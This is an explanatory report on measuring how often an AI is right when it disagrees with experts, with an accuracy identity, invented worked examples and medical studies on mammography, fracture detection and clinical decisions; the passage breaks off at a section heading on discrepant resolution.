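# Who is right when AI and experts disagree: accuracy conditional on disagreement as a measure of AI reliability

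## What accuracy in disagreement means and why overall accuracy does not supply it

Accuracy in disagreement, short for accuracy conditional on disagreement, is the share of cases an AI system gets right among those where its answer differs from the experts' answer. The measure applies wherever AI and experts answer the same question and the truth can be established afterwards, such as whether a mammogram shows a cancer or a CT scan shows a broken vertebra. Most published comparisons of AI systems with people instead report overall accuracy, which is the share of all cases that the AI or the person gets right.

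An AI that answers 94% of questions correctly can still be wrong in most of the cases where it disagrees with a specialist, even if the test is sound and neither party's skill has changed. High overall accuracy is therefore not enough reason to believe the AI over the specialist.

### A table of 1,000 invented cases

Suppose that an AI and an expert answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. All the numbers in this table are invented.

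| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 920 | 20 | 940 |
| AI wrong | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

On the same 1,000 cases, the AI's overall accuracy is 94% and the expert's is 97%, so the accuracy gap (the AI's accuracy minus the expert's) is minus three percentage points. The two give the same answer in 930 cases, called concordant, of which both are right in 920 and both are wrong in 10. They give different answers in the other 70, called discordant, so the disagreement rate is 7%. The AI is right in 20 of these 70 cases, which makes its accuracy in disagreement 29%. Someone who knew only that the AI was 94% accurate and always sided with it would choose the wrong answer in the other 50.

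Filling in such a table requires a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the right answer, such as a biopsy, a proof or a later outcome. Some questions have none. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which deals with checking the notes that AI systems write for doctors, gives an example of a question with a reference standard and one without. If two raters differ about whether a note preserved an emergency-care instruction, one of them has made a mistake, but clinicians can disagree in good faith about whether a note is complete enough. The same paper cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists, working from the same guidelines and transcripts, reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist supplied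 the right answers. For questions like that, the four cells cannot be filled in reliably, so any figure computed from them is unreliable too.

The table also assumes that the two sides judge independently, each answering before it sees the other's answer. An expert who has already read the AI's verdict may drift towards it, which moves cases from one cell to another. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items that resemble the work of supervising AI systems, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. On the items that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, committees of three unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, while committees that had seen three candidate answers from the same model were right 20.6% of the time. The comparison was observational, so the suggestions may not account for the whole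 drop.

### Selection for error, and usually for difficulty

The AI and the expert agree on most cases, and on those cases the person deciding will usually do the same thing whichever one they trust. In the hypothetical table, 920 of the AI's 940 correct answers came from such cases, so its 94% accuracy almost entirely reflects cases where nobody had to choose between the two.

A choice arises in the 70 discordant cases. The question there has two possible answers and the sides have given both, so exactly one side has erred. To look only at disagreements is to discard every case in which both were right, and what remains is thick with mistakes. The AI errs in 6% of all cases and in 71% of the discordant ones; the expert goes from 3% to 29%. Neither has become worse at anything. On yes-or-no questions the two sides' accuracies in disagreement must add up to 100%, so even a pair of judges who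 are each right 99 times in 100 will average 50% on the cases where they part. (Questions with more than two answers allow both sides to be wrong in different ways, and then the sum falls short of 100%.)

The AI can also be the side that is usually right when it and experts disagree. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared an ensemble of fine-tuned language models with the majority verdict of senior experts on 89 items. Both were right on 24, only the AI on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. The AI was therefore right on 63% of all items, but on 71% of the 45 where only one side was right. The unaided committees that Shi and colleagues recruited were closer to Sonnet in accuracy. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and the committees on 62.5%, and Sonnet was the correct side in about 55% of the cases that only one side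 got right. Those committees were made up of crowd workers, though, and a panel of specialists might have done better.

Disagreement selects for error as a matter of logic, but its tendency to select for difficult cases has to be observed, and several medical studies have observed it. *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* compared how language models and practising anaesthetists graded patients' physical health on a standard scale, using short written descriptions. The models agreed with the anaesthetists where the anaesthetists agreed strongly among themselves, and departed from them systematically on the descriptions the anaesthetists had disagreed about. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined mammograms of cancers on which an AI and human readers had reached different conclusions. Readers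 who looked at these images again often described the cancers as having low visibility or indistinct margins, and they agreed poorly with one another.

An accuracy score based mostly on easy cases does not show how accurate an AI is on hard ones. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* reports on an AI that looked for fractures of the neck vertebrae on CT. The AI made 29 mistakes in roughly 325 cases (the total implied by the published percentages), for an overall accuracy of about 91%. Two radiologists had disagreed with each other on 25 of those cases, and the AI was right on 15 of them, or 60%, compared with about 94% on the rest. The 60% is not strictly an accuracy in disagreement, because the disagreement was between two radiologists rather than between the AI and an expert. It does isolate the effect of difficulty, and the 25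 hard cases were too few to lower the overall score by much.

Some disagreements come from a recurring mistake in how one side answers, and the questions involved need not be especially hard. In a set of questions on cultural knowledge, Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet sometimes marked several proposed answers as true, although nearly every question had exactly one true answer. When it did so, the human committees were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When Sonnet marked a single answer, it was right in 133 disagreements and the committees in 20.

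Accuracy in disagreement also depends on whom the AI disagrees with and in which direction. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, researchers in Singapore compared one AI with radiologists at three levels of experience. When the AI and a consultant disagreed, the AI was right in 174 of 319 readings (55%). Against senior residents it was right 63% of the time, and against junior residents 67%. The direction of the disagreement mattered more than the doctor's seniority. When the AI flagged a cancer and the consultant did not, the AI was right in 157 of 236 readings (67%). When the consultant flagged a cancer and the AI did not, the AI was right in 17 of 83 (20%). The 55% figure pools these two cases and describes neither. All these percentages depend on how common cancer was in the test images. In a population with less cancer, a larger share of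 the cases flagged only by the AI would be false alarms.

### The decision that needs the figure

Accuracy in disagreement matters when an AI reaches a conclusion that experts reject and someone must decide whether to act on it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) lists the three responses that scholars have so far proposed for hospitals: the clinician defers to the AI, the clinician overrules it, or another clinician gives an opinion. The choice among them is partly ethical, but it also rests on an assumption about how often the AI is right in such disputes.

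The radiologist Curtis Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine the example of an imaginary AI that finds 95% of the nodules on lung scans, where radiologists find 90%. He said a radiologist will detect some of the 5% that the AI misses, though some people would conclude from these rates that the AI should replace radiologists. The practical problem is therefore getting the radiologist to accept the AI's view when it is right and dismiss it when it is wrong, and the two overall detection rates don't help much with that.

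People who guess an AI's accuracy in disagreement can guess too high or too low. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) pooled ten datasets in which a person made a choice and then saw the AI's. The two differed in about 33% of cases. The AI was right in nearly two thirds of these disagreements, or 21% of all cases, yet people adopted its answer in only 34% of those cases. They would have been more accurate if they had deferred to it more. Deferring to the AI would have reduced accuracy in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which tested an AI on children with brittle-bone disease. Five or more radiologists jointly contradicted the AI 86 times and were right 76 times, so the AI's accuracy in disagreement was 12%. This figure compares the AI with an expert consensus, the answer that a panel or a profession shares. Disagreement with a whole panel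 is different from disagreement with a single reader.

The figure leaves out the ten invented cases in which the AI and the expert were both wrong. If their mistakes were independent, about two such cases would turn up in a thousand (6% of 3%). The table has ten, and the term "shared errors" refers to such an excess. The AI and the expert agree in these cases, so no dispute draws attention to the mistakes. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, a radiologist's staging and an AI's staging agreed for 35 patients, and laboratory examination of the tissue confirmed the staging in 33. Both were wrong about the other two. An AI can have high accuracy in disagreement and still share many of the experts' mistakes, so a hospital that wants to know how many diagnoses are wrong also has to check some of the undisputed ones.

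### Who makes the argument

Few writers state outright that overall accuracy does not determine accuracy in disagreement, and readers have to piece together the full argument from statistics, medicine and epistemology. In writing on the oversight of AI, Shi and colleagues come closest: "standalone accuracy does not determine which judge provides the most useful corrections". They found that human committees, although less accurate overall than the model Gemini 3 Flash, corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of eight datasets. They are concerned with how to combine judges, and do not express the point as a single rate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorts every item into the same four cells and reports that on most of its datasets the cases that only the AI got right far outnumber those that only the human got right. It concludes that because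 the human corrections are few, the problem is one of precision, since one has to find them. In clinical evaluation, the closest short statement of the claim is a figure caption in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, "High agreement can hide missed failures".

Philosophers and ethicists who write about trust in AI more often argue from general reliability. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a practitioner who knows of a more accurate source should "treat it as an expert and align her verdicts with those of the source". In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls the reasoning behind such advice the track-record argument. According to this argument, if an authority reliably outperforms you, adopting its verdict gives you the best chance of being right, and mixing in your own evidence risks making you less accurate.

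This argument is partly right. On yes-or-no questions, the side with the higher accuracy over a set of cases also wins more of the disputes in that set, because the two sides are right or wrong together whenever they agree. In the invented table, the expert wins 50 disputes to the AI's 20, and that difference of 30 cases accounts for the whole accuracy gap. But comparing track records in this way shows only which side wins more often. An adviser who wins 51 disputes in 100 and one who wins 95 are both "more accurate", and a surgeon deciding whether to operate on the adviser's word would want to know which of them she has. Lange does not accept the argument in full either. He would have users treat the AI's output as one reason among others, and withhold deference when the question lies outside the AI's validated domain, when the AI shows systematic bias, when a comparably reliable authority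 disagrees, or when they hold evidence that it plausibly did not consider. His condition about a rival authority applies directly to disputes with experts, though it still depends on the general reliability of both parties. The philosopher Adam Elga's rule for disagreement, by contrast, depends on the chance of being right given that the disagreement has arisen.

The statistical part of the argument comes from vision research, where psychologists and computer scientists ask whether image-recognition networks see as people do. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes that two systems can reach the same average accuracy while failing on different images. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) adds that when both judges are very accurate, the trials on which they agree do little to distinguish them, and most of the information comes from their few errors. *Partial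 success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) gives the example of two judges who are each right 95% of the time. They will both be right or both be wrong on at least 90% of images, even if they never err on the same image.

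## The arithmetic that links overall accuracy to accuracy in disagreement

We can find the limit on how often two 95% accurate judges can disagree by counting their mistakes. The same kind of counting gives an exact formula for their accuracy when they disagree.

### The identity and its bounds

Let A be the share of cases that only the AI gets right, and E the share that only the expert gets right. On yes-or-no questions the two answers differ exactly when one side is right and the other is wrong, so A + E is the disagreement rate. Cases that both get right add equally to both overall accuracies, so A − E is the accuracy gap. Adding the two equations shows that 2A equals the disagreement rate plus the accuracy gap. Dividing by twice the disagreement rate then gives the AI's share of the disagreements:

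accuracy in disagreement = 1/2 + (AI accuracy − expert accuracy) / (2 × disagreement rate)

In the 1,000 invented cases, the AI was right 94% of the time, the expert was right 97% of the time, and they disagreed on 7%. The formula gives the AI's accuracy in the disagreements as 1/2 − 3/14 = 2/7, or about 29%, which matches the direct count of 20 out of 70. It holds for any set of yes-or-no questions that have right answers and that both sides answered, however hard the questions are and whether or not the two sides make their mistakes independently.

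The two accuracies limit the disagreement rate. It is at least as large as the accuracy gap, because neither A nor E can be negative, and it equals the gap when the more accurate side errs only where the other side errs too. It is at most the sum of the two error rates, which it reaches when the two sides never err on the same case. These limits give the following ranges for an AI that is right 95% of the time.

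| Expert's accuracy | Accuracy gap | Possible disagreement rate | AI's accuracy in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +5 points | 5% to 15% | 67% to 100% |
| 95% | 0 | up to 10% | 50% |
| 98% | −3 points | 3% to 7% | 0% to 29% |

The AI is 95% accurate in all three rows, and that figure alone is consistent with any accuracy in disagreement from 0% to 100%. Knowing the expert's accuracy narrows the range to one row of the table, and also knowing the disagreement rate gives the exact value.

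The inner ends of the ranges (67% and 29%) apply when the AI and the expert never err on the same case. The AI's accuracy in disagreement is then the expert's error rate divided by the sum of both error rates, here 10/15 and 2/7. The range depends only on the ratio of the error rates, so an AI that is right 99.5% of the time and an expert who is right 99% of the time have the same range as in the first row, 67% to 100%, even though each makes a tenth as many errors.

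All three inputs have to be measured on the same cases. The formula divides the accuracy gap by twice the disagreement rate, so small errors in the gap become large errors in the result. At a disagreement rate of 7%, misjudging the gap by two points changes the result by 14 points. Comparing an AI's benchmark score with a doctor's accuracy measured in some other hospital could easily misstate the gap by that much.

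*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts from seven clinical tasks that can be used to check the identity. Clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The AI's answers came from a real system in the spinal X-ray and colorectal tasks and were simulated in the other five. The table below compares the AI with the clinicians' first answers. The formula and direct counting give the same values for the last column.

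| Task | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | Disagreement rate | AI's accuracy in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 76% | 33% | 56% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 70% | 59% | 30% | 68% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 79% | 34% | 48% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy video | 83% | 73% | 29% | 68% |
| Inflammatory lesions, capsule endoscopy | 81% | 78% | 21% | 57% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 80% | 83% | 27% | 45% |
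| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 77% | 24% | 42% |

Four of these AIs have overall accuracies between 80% and 83%, yet their accuracy in disagreement ranges from 45% to 68%. The ECG system had the lowest overall accuracy of the seven but did as well in disagreements as the most accurate system, because the doctors reading the ECGs were right only 59% of the time.

### Hard cases, subgroups and other populations

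The identity gives an average over all the cases it covers, and if some are easy and others hard, that average can be a poor guide to either kind. Suppose that in 90% of cases the AI and the expert are each right 99% of the time. In the other 10%, the AI is right half the time and the expert 80% of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent within each group.

Suppose that 90,000 of 100,000 cases are easy and 10,000 are hard. The AI and the expert disagree on about 1,780 of the easy cases, and each is right in half of those. They disagree on 5,000 of the hard cases, where the AI is right in 1,000 and the expert in 4,000. The hard cases therefore account for about 74% of all disagreements, and the AI is right in about 28% of all disagreements. The AI's overall accuracy is 94.1% and the expert's is 97.1%, almost the same as in the invented table, and the identity gives the same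 28%.

The AI is right in half of the easy disagreements and a fifth of the hard ones, so the combined figure describes neither group. It also changes with the mixture of cases. In a screening clinic where only 1% of cases are hard, the same AI and expert would disagree less often, and the AI would be right in 44% of the disagreements. In a referral hospital where 40% are hard, it would be right in 22%. The identity gives the exact figure for either place, but only if someone measures the two accuracies and the disagreement rate there.

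An average can hide even more when mistakes in one direction are much more common than mistakes in the other. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't, independently of each other. The paper uses the example to show how much a second opinion can add. If one of them flags a patient and the other hasn't yet given an opinion, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If the other then flags the patient too, it rises to 83.1%.

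With the same numbers, the AI and the doctor are equally accurate, at about 99%, so the AI is right in 50% of their disagreements. But when only the AI flags a patient, the patient has the disease, and the AI is right, about 2% of the time, compared with about 98% when only the doctor flags the patient.

### Questions with more than two answers

Many disputes with experts are about open questions, such as which disease a patient has or which mechanism explains a result. Here both sides can be wrong in different ways, and such cases count as disagreements although nobody wins them. Let W be the share of all cases in which the two sides give different wrong answers. The disagreement rate is now A + E + W, while the accuracy gap is still A − E, and the formula becomes

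accuracy in disagreement = 1/2 + (AI accuracy − expert accuracy − W) / (2 × disagreement rate)

When there are more than two possible answers, the yes-or-no formula therefore gives an upper limit on accuracy in disagreement. The true figure is lower by half the share of disagreements in which both sides are wrong.

In an invented example, an AI and an expert answer 100 questions, each with many possible answers. Both are right on 30, only the AI on 30, only the expert on 20, and neither on 20. Where both are wrong, they give the same answer on five questions and different answers on 15. The AI is therefore right on 60 questions and the expert on 50. They disagree on 65, and the AI is right on 30 of those, or 46%, so it is wrong in most of their disagreements despite being more accurate overall. The yes-or-no formula would have given 58%. The expert is right in 31% of the disagreements, and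 both are wrong in the other 23%.

When an expert and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, evidence against the expert's answer is evidence for the AI's. This doesn't hold when there are more than two possible answers. A physician who finds a decisive flaw in a colleague's diagnosis can't conclude that the AI's diagnosis is right, because the patient may have a condition that neither suggested.

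### Shared errors

On yes-or-no questions, two sides that are both wrong give the same answer. The disagreement rate is therefore the sum of the two error rates minus twice the share of cases that both get wrong, because each shared error is counted in both rates. For given error rates, more shared errors lower the disagreement rate without changing the accuracy gap. By the formula, the AI's accuracy in disagreement is then further from 50%, higher if the AI is the more accurate side and lower if it is less accurate.

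Shared errors are usually measured by a correlation, which is zero when the AI and the expert err independently and rises towards one as more of their mistakes fall on the same cases. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) give the share of cases that both get wrong as the product of the two error rates plus the correlation times √(AI error × AI accuracy × expert error × expert accuracy). Substituting this into the identity gives accuracy in disagreement from the correlation and the two error rates.

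| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% AI against 90% expert | 68% | 75% | 100% (at 0.69) |
| 95% AI against 98% expert | 28% | 20% | 0% (at 0.62) |

The correlation cannot reach one in either row, because two judges with different error rates cannot make all the same mistakes. It also cannot go far below zero, because accurate judges rarely make the same mistake even when their errors are independent. For an AI that is 95% accurate and an expert who is 90% accurate, the lowest possible correlation is about −0.08, which would lower the AI's accuracy in disagreement from 68% with independent errors to 67%.

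An AI and an expert can be wrong on the same cases without having learned from each other. In the example with easy and hard cases, they judged independently within each group, but they were wrong together in about ten cases per thousand because some cases were harder for both. Independence across all cases would have produced fewer than two such cases per thousand, and the correlation between their mistakes is 0.21. A positive correlation is therefore not enough to tell whether the AI has picked up the experts' habits, for instance by training on their labels.

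### A unanimous panel

The same AI can be likely to be right when one expert disagrees with it and likely to be wrong when three do. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time and experts are each right 90% of the time, with all mistakes independent and only two possible answers. Among 100,000 cases, the AI is right and a given expert wrong in 9,900, while the reverse happens in 900, so the AI is right in 92% of their disagreements. All three experts disagree with the AI in 828 cases, and the AI is right in 99 of those, or 12%.

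In this example, when three experts agree with each other and contradict the AI, the AI is right 12% of the time, compared with 55% when there are two experts. Out of 100,000 cases, all three experts are wrong in 100, and the AI is right in 99 of those. All three are right in 72,900, and the AI is wrong in 729 of those. The AI is therefore right in 99 of the 828 cases in which it contradicts all three.

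*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the general formula for such a panel. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, their unanimous answer is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^K). When three independent experts with 90% accuracy all agree, they are right 99.86% of the time, which is higher than the AI's 99%. The identity still applies if we treat the panel as a single expert and count only the cases on which it is unanimous.

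A split panel is much weaker evidence. Under the same assumptions, only the margin of votes matters, so a two-to-one verdict is equivalent to the opinion of one expert, and the AI that is 99% accurate is right in 92% of its disagreements with such a panel. In one of Sasahara and colleagues' examples, the majority of 14 advisers who are each 70% accurate is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. Splits are also common in large panels. With 20 advisers who are each 90% accurate, at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases. Reports that an AI contradicted the experts can therefore describe quite different situations, and they often omit the vote count.

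The 12% figure assumes that the three experts make their mistakes independently. But experts in one field read the same textbooks, use the same tests and may have trained in the same departments, so they may make the same mistakes. If the three always gave the same answer, they would be equivalent to one expert, and the AI would be right in 92% of its disagreements with them. The true figure lies between 12% and 92%, and even a small correlation between the experts' mistakes can raise it well above 12%.

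Suppose that in a tenth of cases a common influence leads all three experts to the same answer, which is right 90% of the time, and that in the rest they judge independently. Each expert is still 90% accurate, and the correlation between any two experts' mistakes is only 0.1. Yet the AI's accuracy when it disagrees with a unanimous panel rises from 12% to 59%. Independent experts are all wrong in one case per thousand, and the common influence raises this to nearly 11, while the number of cases in which they are all right barely changes (from 729 per thousand to 746). The AI does better because the experts' joint mistakes are now about as common as its own.

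Adding more experts does not fix this. With the same common influence, the AI would be right 71% of the time against ten agreeing experts, more often than against three. Ten independent experts who are each 90% accurate would all be right in only about 35% of cases, so when ten do agree, there is a fair chance that the common influence caused the agreement. Sasahara and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this effect the "paradox of unanimity". In their simulations, correlated panels were unanimously wrong more often than independent panels would be. They add that a person cannot tell from the votes whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong.

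The 12% and 59% figures also assume that the AI's mistakes are independent of the experts'. If the AI instead errs mostly where the experts do, it repeats some of their shared mistakes, but it also contradicts them less often when they are right. Its accuracy in disagreement can therefore rise or fall, depending on how many mistakes it makes outside the cases where the experts fail together.

### When a combination can beat both sides

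Someone who hears both answers might be more accurate than either the AI or the expert alone, which researchers call complementarity or synergy. If this person accepts every answer on which the two agree, their accuracy can differ from the AI's or the expert's only on the disagreements. Always following the AI gets a share of the disagreements right equal to the AI's accuracy in disagreement, and always following the expert gets the rest right. To beat both, the person must pick the right side more often than the better of these two policies would.

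In the 1,000 invented cases, always siding with the expert gives the right answer in 50 of the 70 disagreements. Each switch to the AI's answer gains a correct case if the AI is right and loses one if it is wrong. Switching therefore improves accuracy only if the AI is right in more than half of the switched cases, but it is right in only 29% of disagreements overall. Someone who switched only in the 20 disagreements where the AI is right would gain 20 cases, the most possible, and would still be wrong in the ten cases that both sides got wrong.

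Campagner and colleagues prove this as their main theorem. They define "Human Correction" as the condition that, when the final decision follows the human against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right. "Algorithmic Correction" is the same condition with the roles exchanged. If the final decision always follows the human and the AI when they agree, the combination is more accurate than either alone if and only if both conditions hold. When the AI is more accurate than the human, Human Correction alone is enough.

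The seven clinical tasks studied by Campagner and colleagues fit the arithmetic. In three tasks, the clinicians' final decisions were more accurate than both their own first answers and the AI, and they resolved more disagreements correctly than the better of the two did. For spinal X-rays, the final decisions were right in 86% of disagreements, against 52% for the better of the two, and accuracy rose by nine points. In the other four tasks, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who made poor choices about when to override it. On bleeding risk, they kept their own answer against the AI in 1,059 readings and were right in 410 of them. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", because a strong AI leaves the human few mistakes to correct and many chances to introduce one.

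In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, people who saw AI advice resolved only about half of their disagreements with the AI correctly. They kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where the AI contradicted them and was wrong, but their overall result was low because they also rejected most of its correct answers.

The clinicians in the seven tasks sometimes abandoned an answer they shared with the AI. In the X-ray task they did so 26 times and were right in ten of those cases. Another of Campagner and colleagues' theorems accounts for this by requiring the gains from resolving disagreements to outweigh the net loss from abandoning shared answers.

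Campagner and colleagues assume conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, the human's answer gives no information about the AI's. Their main theorem does not need this assumption, since it follows from counting cases. That is fortunate, because in all seven tasks the human and the AI were both wrong more often than independent errors across all cases would predict, though only slightly so for knee MRI and X-rays. The theorem does need the assumption that there are only two possible answers. With more than two, the human and the AI can both be wrong when they disagree and the final decision follows the human. The condition must then compare how often the human was right and the AI wrong with how often the reverse happened.

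Guo and colleagues make the stronger claim that complementarity becomes impossible once the correlation of errors passes a threshold. They consider every rule that combines two answers with two confidence scores. They model confidence with signal detection theory, in which each judge receives a noisy signal and is more confident the further that signal lies from the dividing line. As the correlation rises, both sides are unsure in a larger share of disagreements, so confidence becomes less useful for choosing between them. Their proof compares the best possible rate of choosing correctly with the more accurate side's accuracy in disagreement, as the identity requires.

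The threshold itself is harder to accept. Guo and colleagues say that two judges who are each 80% accurate can complement each other only if their error correlation is below 0.8. But their formula gives a threshold of 3.2 for such judges, which rules nothing out because a correlation cannot exceed 1, and a footnote restricts the formula to judges who do little better than guessing. By the identity, two 80% judges with an error correlation of 0.8 still disagree on 6.4% of cases, and each is right in half of those. Anyone who could pick the right side in those cases more often than chance would beat both judges, by about three points if they always picked correctly. Higher correlation reduces the possible gain, but whether anyone can achieve it depends on what they know about the disputed cases.

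Knowing which side flagged a cancer can help settle a disagreement. In the Singapore mammography readings, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants. Calling a cancer whenever either side flagged one would have been right in 223 of the 319 disagreements, or 70%, without considering how confident either side was. Campagner and colleagues call this rule "diagnostic alertness". It did well partly because cancers were common in that set of images.

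Guo and colleagues' data support the direction of their claim. They analysed 4,000 pairs of people and image classifiers sorting pictures into 16 categories. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average from the best combination, and pairs above it gained 0.3, which was not distinguishable from zero. The arithmetic predicts such a difference, because pairs that share more mistakes disagree less and have less to gain from being combined. For questions with K answers, Guo and colleagues divide the threshold by √(K − 1), reasoning that more answers give judges more ways to make different mistakes.

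All of this assumes that someone knows how the AI performs. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) covers the case where a person knows their own track record and how their forecasts relate to the AI's, but not how well the AI's forecasts track the truth. If they knew that too, any information in the AI's forecasts that their own lacked would help them. Without it, they need a rule that helps at every level of AI performance they consider possible. A scientist might be in this position because collecting a language model's predictions for hundreds of experiments takes an afternoon, while running the experiments would take years.

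Such a rule exists if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors do not correlate positively with the person's. If the errors do correlate positively, the rule exists only when their largest plausible overlap is smaller than the AI's lowest plausible informativeness multiplied by the fraction of the person's signal that is noise. The more the errors overlap, the better the AI or the worse the human has to be. Byun and Wilder found positive correlations between the errors of GPT-5 and of human forecasters. They tried to remove the correlation by prompting, for example by telling the model to argue against the obvious view, but the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

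Their theorem concerns numerical forecasts scored by squared error, so it does not involve a disagreement rate or accuracy in disagreement. Its favourable condition is also hard to meet on yes-or-no questions, where the mistakes of accurate judges cannot be strongly negatively correlated, and independent mistakes are close to the best case.

### Treating shared evidence as independent

People who combine opinions often overlook the evidence those opinions share, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues build a Bayesian model of a person who makes this mistake. The person and the AI have each seen some of the many separate pieces of evidence about a quantity, and the overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each estimate is but combines the two as if they shared no evidence, and so counts the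 shared evidence twice.

Hearing the AI can make a person less accurate on average if they neglect the overlap between its evidence and their own, but not if they allow for it correctly. Suppose the person's evidence is as informative as general background knowledge, and the overlap is 0.7. If the AI's evidence is a fifth as informative as the person's, hearing the AI raises the expected squared error from 0.50 to 0.51. Hearing the AI begins to help when its evidence is 0.8 times as informative as the person's, but above about 1.06 times, the AI alone does better than the assisted person. The assisted person does better than both the AI alone and the unassisted person only between those two values.

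If the overlap is below one half, the AI always helps such a person, however weak the AI is. In this example, if the overlap is above 0.75, the assisted person never does better than both the AI alone and the same person without it. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap depends mainly on the field and stays roughly constant as AI systems improve, provided the systems keep drawing on the same pool of evidence. New sensors would change the overlap, as would doctors looking at different evidence.

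The model deals with estimates on a scale, and its overlap coefficient measures shared evidence rather than shared mistakes, so it does not directly give an accuracy in disagreement. Correlation neglect still distorts judgements about disagreements. If a common influence determined a tenth of the three 90% accurate experts' answers, someone who assumed the experts were independent would give the 99% accurate AI a 12% chance of being right when it disagreed with all three, but its actual chance would be 59%.

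## Deciding who was right and estimating the rate

The formulas use counts of right and wrong answers. To get those counts, researchers must collect both sides' answers, decide which of them conflict, find out who was right, and allow for chance. Statistical methods can correct for some shortcuts, such as uneven sampling, but others cause errors that can't be removed afterward.

### What counts as a disagreement

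Two answers can differ without conflicting. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) evaluates an AI system on questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Two annotators wrote reference answers, and a senior haematologist settled the pairs that did not directly agree and sorted them into five groups. In the first four, both answers meant the same thing, both were right at different levels of detail, the record was ambiguous, or one annotator had made a slip that would not change a clinical decision. Only the fifth group held clinically significant disagreements, where the two conclusions called for different treatment.

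A careless rule for what counts as a disagreement can distort the result. Suppose a researcher also counts 30 of the 1,000 invented cases as disagreements, although both sides gave the same right answer in different words. The AI would then be right in 50 of 100 disagreements instead of 20 of 70, and the expert would be right in 80 of the 100. Researchers should fix the rule before anyone knows who was right, because otherwise they could dismiss as trivial the disputes their preferred side lost.

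Each side then has to answer before seeing the other's answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends having several clinicians rate the same cases, hiding the AI's score and the other clinicians' ratings on the first pass, and choosing in advance how to settle conflicts. Using several clinicians also shows how often they disagree with one another. If any two of them disagree in 7% of cases, an AI that disagrees with a clinician in 7% of cases does so no more often than a colleague would.

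### The reference standard and the adjudicator

*Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives non-binding recommendations for evaluating medical tests. A reference standard may combine several tests with follow-up of the patient, but it must not use the result of the test under study. If experts have to construct a standard, the FDA recommends that they do so independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects a specimen.

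Researchers often have to construct a reference standard. In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) note that most conditions have no single error-free test, and they survey studies that relied on expert panels instead. Sometimes a later outcome shows who was right, but often only if one of the two possible decisions was made.

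A panel may need the very information that the study is testing. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol of a trial comparing two kinds of bowel scan, describes this problem. A panel that sees the scans may give them too much weight and make them look more accurate than they are, which is called incorporation bias, but a panel that doesn't see them may get the diagnosis wrong. One remedy is for the panel to form an opinion without the scans, then look at them and make a final decision. The METRIC team thought this impractical on the scale of their trial, but a study that adjudicates only disputes has far fewer cases to review.

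An adjudicator settling a dispute between an AI and an expert could answer the question first, then see the two conflicting answers without names and in random order. An adjudicator who knows which answer came from the AI may favour or discount it. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists assessed 50 lung cancer cases without seeing the AI systems' predictions, the benchmark's own labels or each other's assessments.

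The adjudicator should also be allowed to say that both sides were wrong, or that the evidence does not settle the question. When a question has more than two possible answers, both sides can be wrong, and an adjudicator who must name a winner will then count one of them as right. Jenniskens and colleagues, in an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, used simulations to study a related problem, and warn that forcing expert panels to give yes-or-no verdicts when some patients' diagnoses remain uncertain can bias the measured accuracy of a test.

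### Discrepant resolution and the FDA's objection

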